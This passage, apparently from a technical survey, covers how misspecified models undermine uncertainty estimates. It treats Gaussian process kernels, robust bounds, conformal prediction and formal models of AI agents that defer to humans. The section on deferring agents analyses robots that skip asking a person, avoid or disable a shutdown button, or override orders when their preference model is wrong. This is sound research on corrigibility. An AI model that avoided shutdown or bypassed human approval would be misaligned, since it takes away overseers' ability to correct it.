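| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 0.198 | 0.878 | 35% |
| Squared exponential, length scale 0.2 (true) | 0.795 | 0.795 | 95% |
| Squared exponential, length scale 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 97% |
| Matérn-1/2, length scale 1 | 0.574 | 0.823 | 84% |

The wrong length scale makes the prediction only about 10% worse than the best possible one, but it cuts the score to a quarter of its proper value. Someone who judges the model by its average accuracy might not notice anything wrong. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a benchmark on a two-dimensional polynomial system. Squared exponential kernels predicted more accurately than a Matérn-5/2 kernel, but their nominal 95% intervals covered only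 about 34% of test points, compared with 74.5% for the Matérn.

A length scale that is too short is safe here but not very useful. At 0.1, the reported standard deviation is almost the same as with no data, so a filter would rarely let the system act.

### Certainty far from the data

In the example the new input is at least close to the observation. With the squared exponential kernel, which they call the Gaussian kernel, Karvonen and Oates prove that the score also collapses far from any data. If the inputs lie in an interval of length L and there are n noise-free observations anywhere in it, the variance everywhere in the interval is at most

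2 × (√2 L/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!.

When L equals the length scale, ten observations reduce the variance to below 0.0006 across the whole interval, even if all ten are clustered at one end.

This follows from the extreme smoothness of the functions the kernel allows. They are analytic, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere, as two points determine a line. Under a model that assumes an analytic function, dense local data can therefore amount to complete information about distant inputs. In the earlier example, the function equals x up to 1 and x² beyond it, and the training data come only from [−1, 1]. With a fixed squared exponential kernel, the score at x = 3 goes to zero as data accumulate there in [−1, 1], although none of the data carry information about the change at x = 1.

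For Matérn kernels, by contrast, Karvonen and Oates prove a lower bound on the variance that depends on the distance to the nearest observation, so the score at x can approach zero only if observations come arbitrarily close to x. They recommend a low-order Matérn kernel as the default, and note that popular packages such as GPy and scikit-learn still default to the squared exponential.

The rate in this theorem is faster than the rate at which the model's variance shrinks in practice. Computers lose numerical precision with as few as eight noise-free points, so software adds a small artificial noise variance, which raises the score. With noise, the model's variance still goes to zero everywhere once the inputs fill some small region, but the theorem for that case gives no rate. Karvonen and Oates concede that the kernel is far less dangerous with noisy data and often works.

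### Refitting the kernel

Few practitioners keep the kernel fixed. They usually choose its parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the observed values. The score then depends on those values. With readings of 1 at 0 and −1 at 0.2, maximum likelihood gives the shortest length scale allowed, and the score at the midpoint rises from 0.007 to nearly 1.

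Refitting only the kernel's overall scale factor helps less. In the same example, it raises the score from 0.007 to 0.050, which is still less than a third of the actual error.

Refitting the length scale can also make the problem worse, because the fit accounts only for roughness that shows up in the readings. If the true length scale is 0.2, the readings at 0 and 0.2 differ by less than 0.1 about 9% of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives a length scale of 2 or more, which makes the score between the readings even smaller. The hot spot between two temperature sensors is an example, since the two sensors give similar readings and the refitted model is therefore too smooth.

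More data make such coincidences rarer, but other problems remain. As in ordinary regression, the fitted noise variance can absorb part of the model's error, and Rivera notes that this happens when a squared exponential kernel is too smooth. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) studies the same mechanism in problems where researchers infer a hidden field from indirect measurements. There, the standard check compares simulated observations with real ones, and it does not reveal the model's error because the noise estimate is inflated. Refitting also cannot correct the squared exponential kernel's certainty far from the data. Karvonen and Oates explain that a shorter length scale slows the fall of the variance both near the data and far from them, so if the score goes to zero where the data are, it goes to zero everywhere.

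*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) tested GP intervals adjusted by a conformal method. Average coverage matched the intended level when the kernel parameters came from an independent dataset, but it was worse when the parameters came from the data used for prediction, especially in small samples.

One repair is to compare the score with errors on held-out points. *Kernel Model Validation* (2025) recommends choosing kernels this way, and observes that research on wrong kernels in regression has mostly studied only the mean prediction. Rivera goes further and corrects the variance. At each observed input, Rivera's method divides the cross-validated squared error, minus the noise, by the model's variance. It then smooths these ratios over the input space and multiplies the variance at a new input by the local ratio. In simulations, this improved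 coverage substantially when the kernel was too smooth, but made intervals wider than necessary when the kernel was right. By default, the method also limits each ratio to between 0.5 and 4. In the single-observation example, the true ratio is about 20, so the limited correction could at most double the score, to 0.396, when the actual error is 0.878.

Rivera also states a theorem that the extra error from a kernel of the wrong smoothness approaches a positive constant as data fill the domain, even after refitting. This seems too strong. In *Optimal recovery and uncertainty quantification for distributed Gaussian process regression*, Hadji, Hesslink and Szabó (2022) bound the average error of a GP by its squared bias, its variance and a technical term that is usually negligible. With a fixed kernel of the kinds they treat, the bias and variance both go to zero as the sample grows, so the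 extra error should too. Hadji and colleagues also prove that slightly enlarged credible sets cover the truth with probability approaching 1 if the posterior variance shrinks no faster than the squared bias. If the variance shrinks faster, coverage goes to 0, even though the predictions keep improving.

### Coverage that goes to zero after refitting

The squared bias outgrows the variance when maximum likelihood chooses the length scale of a squared exponential kernel. Hadji and Szabó (2019) prove this in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* for the Gaussian white noise model, an idealized form of regression in which one observes a whole curve through noise that shrinks like 1/√n. They write the curve as a sum of waves of increasing frequency with coefficients f₁, f₂, .... Their prior, which closely approximates the squared exponential kernel, gives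 coefficient fᵢ the variance e^(−i/a)/a, where a larger a corresponds to a shorter length scale.

The theorem concerns self-similar functions, whose fine detail fades at a steady rate. Formally, there are constants m, M and β such that

m ≤ i^(1+2β) f_i² ≤ M for every i,

where a larger β means a smoother function. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability, with distance measured by the squared difference averaged over the whole curve. Hadji and Szabó's Theorem 2.2 says that if maximum likelihood chooses a, the probability that the ball contains the true function goes to zero for every self-similar function, and does so uniformly over the class. This remains true if one inflates the radius by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n), which includes every constant factor.

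A rough calculation based on their bounds shows where √(log n) comes from. The posterior mean keeps the coefficients up to about J = a log(n/a) and shrinks the later ones almost to zero. Each coefficient it keeps contributes about 1/n to the posterior variance, for a total of J/n. The coefficients it drops contribute a squared bias of about J^(−2β). The variance and squared bias are equal when J^(1+2β) = n. But the maximum likelihood estimate of a is so small that J^(1+2β) is at most about n/log n. The squared bias is then larger than the variance by a factor of roughly log n, and the bias exceeds the ball's radius by a factor of roughly √(log n).

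This factor grows slowly, from 2.6 at n = 1,000 to 3.7 at a million, but Hadji and Szabó found serious failures in simulations with as few as 100 observations. They ran ordinary regression with a self-similar curve and recorded how often the 95% interval at a given point contained the true value. At the curve's maximum, coverage was 1% with 100 observations and 0% with 1,000. At x = 0.25 it fell from 84% to 57%, and at x = 0.75 it stayed above 90%. Over the same range of sample sizes, the average interval width shrank from 0.40 to 0.18. A filter that checks whether the function might exceed a limit would therefore have become more permissive with more data and missed the highest point almost every time.

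For analytic functions, whose coefficients decay exponentially, the same procedure does cover the truth with probability approaching 1 if one enlarges the ball by a large enough constant. Hadji and Szabó also offer two repairs for rougher functions. The first inflates the radius by a multiple of log n and works for "polished tail" functions, in which the total energy of the fine detail beyond any frequency is at most a fixed multiple of the energy in the next block of frequencies. The second multiplies the fitted a by log n, which in effect shortens the length scale, and enlarges the ball by a constant. They prove that this works for self-similar functions.

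They prefer to adjust a, because inflating the radius gives very wide intervals. But at the curve's maximum, the adjustment raised coverage to between 35% and 55%, while inflation raised it to at least 96%. With 1,000 observations, the average interval was 0.43 wide after the adjustment and 1.25 after inflation. For a filter, inflation seems the better choice despite the wider intervals, because a guarantee about the curve as a whole still allows large errors at the points that matter most.

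No method can remove the need for such conditions. Statisticians call a confidence set honest if it covers every function in the class with the stated probability, and adaptive if its size also shrinks at the best possible rate for each degree of smoothness. As Hadji and Szabó explain, a set generally can't be both honest and adaptive over a wide range of smoothness. A smooth function and the same function with ripples too faint to detect from n observations produce nearly the same data, so a set small enough for the smooth function will miss the rippled one. The polished tail condition rules out this kind of hidden detail, but no dataset can confirm that the condition holds.

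### A bound that holds at every input

Work on safe control often starts from a different assumption, a limit on the complexity of the true function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) give a version that users can compute, in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the noise,

|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

for all inputs and all sample sizes at once, where

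β = B + R √(log det(K + λ̄I) − 2 log δ).

Here β is a multiplier, unrelated to the smoothness above. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ. B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures its complexity relative to the kernel.

Karvonen and Oates show that, without noise, σ(x) is also the largest error that the GP can make at x on any function with norm 1 or less. For a function with norm B, the largest error is B times as big, which is why the norm appears in β. The square root in the formula for β covers the noise.

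SafeOpt, which only tries actions that its confidence bounds show to be safe, relies on this kind of bound. Some other methods replace the norm with a limit on the function's slope, which must also be known. The norm bound requires that f belong to the kernel's function space, so that its norm is finite, and that B be at least as large as that norm. Data can show that B is too small but never that it is large enough. With length scale 1, for example, any function that passes through 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.2 has a norm of at least 10. Readings of 1 and 1.02 fit a function with a small norm, but they also fit one that oscillates between them and has an enormous norm. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a good B is hard to find. They also report that control engineers commonly pick a constant β without justification, which voids the guarantee.

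Whether a function belongs to the space depends on its energy at high frequencies. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, the squared norm is the sum over all frequencies ω of the function's energy at ω times a weight proportional to e^(ℓ²ω²/2)/ℓ. At ω = 10, the weight is about 37 for a length scale of 0.2 and about 5 × 10²¹ for a length scale of 1. The bump e^(−x²/0.08) has norm 1 for length scale 0.2, but its norm is infinite for any length scale of 0.283 or more, so no value of B makes the bound apply. If the model has length scale 1 and someone sets B = 1, then after one noise-free observation at the top of the bump, the bound limits the error at x = 0.2 to 0.198, while the actual error is 0.374.

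The spaces are therefore nested. If the assumed length scale is shorter than the true one, f stays in the space, but if it is longer, f may fall outside. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that their bound still holds "without change" if the user underestimates the length scale. This needs a small correction, because the norm of f can grow by a factor of up to (true length scale/assumed length scale)^(d/2) in d dimensions, so B may have to grow as well. For true and assumed length scales of 0.5 and 0.2 in one dimension, the factor is 1.58.

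Their experiments support the general rule. They generated 50 random functions, drew 10,000 datasets of 50 noisy observations for each, and counted how often each function left its bounds. With functions of length scale 0.5 and a model of length scale 0.2, this never happened, presumably because the bound has some slack. With the length scales reversed, 2 of the 50 functions left their bounds more often than the permitted rate δ when δ = 0.1, and 13 did when δ = 0.0001. The overly smooth model also had a smaller β (3.88 instead of 4.20 at δ = 0.1) because a smoother kernel lowers the determinant in the formula, so the wrong kernel reduced the safety margin when it should have been larger.

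The failures appeared only when Fiedler and colleagues built the test functions from an orthonormal basis of the function space. When they used the more common method of adding up randomly placed kernel functions, no function violated the bounds more often than allowed. A simulation may therefore show no failures because it doesn't include the difficult functions.

### When the kernel is off by a known amount

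Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound for a kernel that differs from the true one by at most ε̃ at every pair of inputs. To account for this difference, the bound raises the noise variance in the formula for β from λ to λ + nε̃, adds a term to the posterior variance, and widens the interval in proportion to the size of the observed values. The interval's width stays above zero even where σ is zero. In their experiment with the overly long length scale, the new bound contained every function in every repetition.

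However, the intervals were about 96 wide on average at δ = 0.01. A function with norm 2, like the example plotted in the paper, always stays within two prior standard deviations of zero, so an interval four prior standard deviations wide and centered on zero is certain to contain it before anyone collects data. The robust interval would be narrower than this only if the prior standard deviation were above 24. It is so wide partly because ε̃ is large. Two squared exponential kernels with variance 1 and length scales of 0.2 and 0.5 differ by as much as 0.59, which adds about 30 to the noise variance with 50 observations. The theorem is more useful when the kernel error is small, but the user still has to know a bound on that error.

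Bogunovic and Krause (2021) measure the mismatch in the function instead of the kernel. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* studies bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. The true reward function may lie outside the kernel's space, but some function in the space with norm at most B must be within ε of it everywhere. The usual confidence bounds are then no longer valid. Bogunovic and Krause prove that errors of size ε in t observations can shift the posterior mean by up to

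(ε√t/√λ) σ(x),

so they add ε√t/√λ to β. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, that adds 1 to β after 100 observations and 10 after 10,000.

The added term grows because σ alone shrinks too fast. If an algorithm always samples where σ is largest, the largest remaining σ falls roughly as 1/√t times a slowly growing factor. Multiplying by √t cancels the 1/√t, so the guaranteed error never drops below a multiple of ε. A filter with a fixed threshold on σ would eventually accept everything, whatever the value of ε.

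For a known ε, their algorithm's regret is the usual regret plus a term of order εT√γ after T rounds, where γ measures how much T observations can reveal about a function under the kernel. If ε is unknown, another of their algorithms achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. In rounds of doubling length, it samples the most uncertain actions and then discards actions that look clearly worse than the best. It uses the ordinary confidence bounds, which may be wrong, so it can discard the best action. Bogunovic and Krause show that a nearly best action always remains, which is enough to limit regret. A safety filter can't rely on the same argument, because it needs a valid bound for the particular action it is about to allow, which requires knowing ε.

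ε also depends on the norm bound B, so it is not fixed by the problem alone. With kernels such as the squared exponential, functions in the space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely if their norms are allowed to be large enough. The user can therefore make ε smaller by choosing a larger B, and has to commit to a pair of values that the data cannot verify.

Even the best algorithm can't avoid some loss. Bogunovic and Krause consider a reward that is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. An algorithm that samples only other points gets only zeros, so it never finds this point and loses ε in every round. A GP filter would miss a hazard confined to such a small spot in the same way, because dense measurements nearby make σ small at the hazard under any continuous kernel.

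## Formal models of agents that defer when unsure

The filters described so far compare a score with a threshold that a designer has chosen. Some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that decide for themselves when to ask a person. Such an agent is unsure what people want or how the world works, so it can learn from a person's decision and calculate how much that information is worth. The value of asking then serves as the uncertainty score, and the penalty for asking serves as the threshold. The safety proofs for these agents assume, in some form, that the agent assigns the truth a nonzero probability.

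### The value of letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's sole goal is to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows U.

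A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask can get the better of acting and switching off, max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The expected gain is G = E[max(U, 0)], and the expected loss is L = E[max(−U, 0)]. Since E[U] = G − L, the value of deferring is G − max(G − L, 0), which is the smaller of G and L. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the robot is certain of the sign of U, because then either G or L is zero.

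| Robot's belief about U | Best without asking | Asking a rational person | Value of asking | Value of asking a person who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 or −6, equally likely | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| +1 or +3, equally likely | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| +2 (99%) or −10 (1%) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 0.10 | −0.14 |

If U is +4 or −6, asking is worth 2. If the robot wrongly believes that U is +1 or +3, it sees no value in asking, and any small drawback, such as a delay, makes it act without asking. But the true U may be −10, and the person would have stopped the action if asked.

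The robot in this example is uncertain about the size of U, but not about its sign. A belief that U is equally likely to be +1 or +1,001 has a standard deviation of 500, yet asking is still worth nothing. Using a belief that gives some probability to both signs doesn't help much either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues often use a normal distribution, which does this, but with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value of asking is only about 0.000004. Almost any drawback to asking outweighs that.

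In the table's last column, the person sometimes errs and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)), one of the models Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider. A robot that believes U is +1 or +3 expects to lose 0.21 by asking, because the person might block a good action. It therefore bypasses the person even when there is no penalty for asking. With a true U of −10, this person, if asked, would have wrongly allowed the action only about once in 22,000 cases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch, and this example shows that it is not sufficient.

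Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

Learning can also remove the incentive to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent unsure of its goal may do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If its model is right, it at least knows what people want. If the model is wrong, its belief can narrow around a wrong goal, as posteriors do around wrong parameter values in misspecified parametric models, and the agent then expects no benefit from asking even though it is still wrong.

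### Sign errors and missing features

A programming mistake can produce this kind of belief. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on an unknown preference of the person. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot compute the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Because of the error, the robot gets −50 in 5% of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

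Adding a shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because 2 and 54 are also above 0. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the average rises to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state where the person can press the button, it does, and the average is negative again. Carey also tries compensating the robot for what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

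The 10% error rate is only an illustration, and the example violates the off-switch theorem's assumptions, so it does not contradict the theorem. But Carey argues that people most need a shutdown button when the designers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that requires a correct prior and reward function does not hold in those cases. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately from the rest of the system.

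In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a subtler mistake, which is giving the robot the wrong set of features for modelling what a person values. The robot assumes that the person values a weighted sum of an action's features, and it estimates the weights from the person's orders. With the right features, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can correct the person's slips. With irrelevant features added, it obeys more than it would with the right ones and still does better than a robot that always obeys. With features missing, it obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

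Suppose a robot's model of a person's preferences has only one feature, on which three actions score −1, 0 and 1. Any nonzero weight on that feature makes one of the two extreme actions the best. If the person orders the middle action for a reason the model cannot represent, the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrides it.

Milli and colleagues use such unexplained orders to detect missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. With maximum likelihood estimates, they will if any set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. If too many orders fail the check, the robot obeys from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally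 well when none were.

However, the test loses power as the robot's model gains features. Ten actions described by nine features almost always form a simplex, the nine-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and each corner of a simplex is the best action under some set of weights. In the simulated task, which has ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacks one feature would therefore pass every time. Milli and colleagues sensibly recommend that designers err on the side of too many features, but this makes any feature that is still missing harder to detect.

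Carey gives a case in which the test fails completely. A robot fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". It sees the person choose "a" every time, predicts this perfectly, and then performs the bad version for as long as it runs. If the good version is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. Steinhardt and Evans note more generally that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but offers less help with inferring unobserved quantities correctly. A person's values are unobserved in these models, so accurate predictions of the person's orders are weak evidence that the robot has inferred those values correctly.

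### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that also doesn't know how the world works. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models and a prior weight for each. At every step it ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

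The agent decides whether to ask its mentor for help by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It asks for help when the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive margin. It also asks for help when its worst-case value is zero, which means that every plan looks disastrous under some plausible model.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

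1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E).

Here μ is the true world, and μ_E is a hypothetical world that is identical to μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The prior weight of μ_E, w(μ_E), is a fixed fraction of w(μ).

In the proof, μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens, so the data before then don't change the ratio of their weights. The true model's weight rarely falls far, since the probability that it ever drops to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the plausible models. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

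The limit on how far the weight can fall holds only for the true model, and only if its prior weight is positive. If w(μ) is zero, w(μ_E) is zero too, and the formula guarantees nothing. If the prior weight is positive but small, β must be very close to 1. For example, when w(μ_E) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the true model's weight unless that weight is zero.

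Part of the protection should remain even if the model class is wrong. Every model in the class has a companion that predicts disaster after E, and the ratio of their weights stays fixed until E happens. As long as some model keeps a substantial weight, its companion does too, and a β close enough to 1 keeps the companion in the set. The agent therefore avoids E because E is new, without having to predict what E would do, and it avoids harmless new events for the same reason.

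The performance results depend more heavily on the model class containing the true world. They rely on a lemma that the top models' predictions all converge to those of the true world. They also need the mentor's actual policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor. If the class lacks the true world, the top models can all make the same false prediction, and the worst case among them is then false too. The agent may stop asking the mentor even though its plan is worse than the mentor's.

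### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar mathematics to a filter that checks another agent's actions. If several theories fit the data and one of them is right, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the right theory's estimate, even if nobody knows which theory that is. The oracle applies this idea to theories weighted by their posterior probability, and the filter rejects an action if the highest estimate exceeds a limit.

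If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the oracle picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, the harm this theory predicts is always at least the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes.

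For data that are not independent, the oracle ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. If the true theory's prior is zero, no positive α meets this condition.

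Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with noisy rewards, and a reward above a limit causes an explosion. The oracle had 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, including the true one. A 95% guarantee therefore requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the filter rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as one that averages the theories' harm estimates.

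A coin example shows what happens when the true theory has no prior weight. Suppose an action does harm if a coin lands heads. The coin is fair, but the oracle considers only two theories, a 90% and a 10% chance of heads, and gives them equal prior probability. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the two theories by nine. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

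If one of the two theories were true, the theorem with α = 0.001 would limit the probability of ever underestimating the harm to about 0.2%. But the coin is fair, and there is a 38% chance that tails leads by at least four after 100 tosses. The set then contains only the 10% theory, so the filter's estimate of the harm probability is at most 10% for an action that does harm half the time. Taking the worst case over theories doesn't help, because the theory that predicts more harm has dropped out of the set.

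The set offers some protection when the data cannot distinguish two theories. For example, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both remain in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can then avoid a first act of tampering.

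### Larger hypothesis classes

One way to guard against a wrong model is to include so many hypotheses that the truth is almost certainly among them. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class containing essentially every world that a computer program could simulate, which would make their assumption harmless. But computing the posterior over such a class is intractable in general. Carey adds that designers will have to rely on approximations and heuristics, any of which may contain a critical error.

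A larger class of theories also makes the filter more cautious. With equal prior weights, each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of theories and halves the weight of the true one. In Bengio and colleagues' theorem, α must then be half as large, which lets less probable theories block an action. They list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

In some settings, no computable class may be large enough to contain the true environment. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that an agent must be more expressive than its environment to include that environment among its hypotheses. This is impossible if the environment contains other agents that are as capable as the learner, or that can predict it. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against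 the whole class may itself lie outside the class. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Finding a natural class that contains its own learners is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Bengio and colleagues also suggest deriving bounds from theories that explain only part of the data. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework Diffractor and Vanessa introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, takes this approach to the problem of wrong priors. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes it as meant for agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

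The simplest version replaces each probability distribution with a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. In the coin example, a hypothesis could be that the chance of heads lies anywhere between 10% and 90% and may change from toss to toss. This hypothesis is true of the fair coin, while both of the oracle's original theories were false. An agent that assumes the worst case would put the probability of harm at 90% and not take the action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses worst-case expectations of this kind, called lower expectations, for planning and adds an offset term to each distribution.

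The agent's class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be incomplete. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, the interval from 10% to 90% is wrong, and a filter that relies on it will underestimate the harm. Widening the interval to run from 0% to 100% ensures that it is always right, but the filter would then block every action that could possibly do harm.

Kosoy and Pathak study how hard it is to learn with such hypotheses. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always taking the action whose worst case under the true hypothesis is best. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved regret bounds for this setting, but without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for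 a special case with linear rewards and constraints, whose regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely to exist.

Low regret also does not guarantee safety. Kosoy and Pathak first present a simpler algorithm, with regret of order T^(2/3), that keeps updating its guess about which average outcomes are possible for each action. If the guess contains no possible outcome for some action, the algorithm tries that action to learn about it, whereas a safety filter should avoid it. Trying the action makes sense in their setting because the loss in each round is limited and the game always continues.

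Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumption that all mistakes are recoverable. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result depends on the critical assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Under that assumption, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

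*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the agent acts alone if the current state is close to states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. The agent needs a suitable measure of distance, but it doesn't need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which it never observes. If the distance measure ignores the feature that makes a state dangerous, the agent will treat a dangerous state as familiar and won't ask.

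## Guarantees from held-out data and from feedback

The guarantees for Gaussian processes and for agents that defer hold only if the designer's assumptions about the world are right. Conformal methods work with any model, however wrong, because they compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They need either past outcomes that resemble the future ones or a steady supply of new outcomes.

### Split conformal prediction

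*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version. An analyst splits the data in two and fits a model f to the first part. For each of the m cases in the second part, the calibration set, the analyst computes a score, such as the absolute error |y − f(x)|, and then takes the k-th smallest score, q, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. For the absolute error, the interval f(x) ± q contains the outcome of a new case with probability at least 1 − α.

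The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(m + 1). With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error and the probability is 90/100. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. With fewer than nine calibration cases at this α, k is larger than m and the interval has to be infinite.

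The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent cases in each set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

For the straight line fitted to y = x² on [−1, 1], a large calibration set gives q = 0.477 at α = 0.1, so the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.81. More data does not narrow the interval, because the held-out errors include the line's bias. But the interval is the same at x = 3, where the true value is 9, far outside it.

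A constant width is also useless as an uncertainty score, since a threshold on it would accept either everything or nothing. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that fixed-size sets often understate the uncertainty of hard cases and overstate that of easy ones. A common alternative divides each error by the model's own uncertainty σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± qσ(x) with q as the multiplier. If a Gaussian process reports a quarter of the right standard deviation everywhere, q is four times as large and corrects the error. If the standard deviation is too small only in some places, no single multiplier can correct it.

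### Setting a filter's threshold

The same counting argument can set a filter's threshold, and designers use versions of it for robots and for language models that may abstain. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to warning systems, using only past cases that turned out to be unsafe.

Suppose a designer has records of 19 unsafe cases, and the filter blocks any action whose uncertainty score is at least as high as the lowest score among them. A new unsafe case gets through only if its score is lower than all 19, which has a probability of at most 1/20, so the filter misses at most 5% of unsafe cases, whatever the score measures. Luo and colleagues find that about 30 unsafe cases are enough in practice for a 5% miss rate without too many false alarms. The standard bound they use for comparison certifies a fixed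 threshold and would require about 600 cases at 95% confidence.

A bad score makes the filter overcautious. If the score is unrelated to danger, a filter that blocks 95% of unsafe actions also blocks about 95% of safe ones. On real driving data, with a good model of how other cars move, Luo and colleagues kept the miss rate below the bound, and false alarms were below 1% in many setups.

Unlike Seo and colleagues' threshold, this one limits silent failures. But the designer needs records of unsafe cases, and the bound applies only to new dangers that are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

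### Coverage for each group and each input

Suppose an interval has 90% coverage overall but never covers one group that makes up 5% of cases. That group accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points of misses. The other 95% of cases share the remaining 5 points, so the interval misses only 5/95, or 5.3%, of them. Most users therefore get better coverage than the promised 90%, even though the interval is always wrong for the small group.

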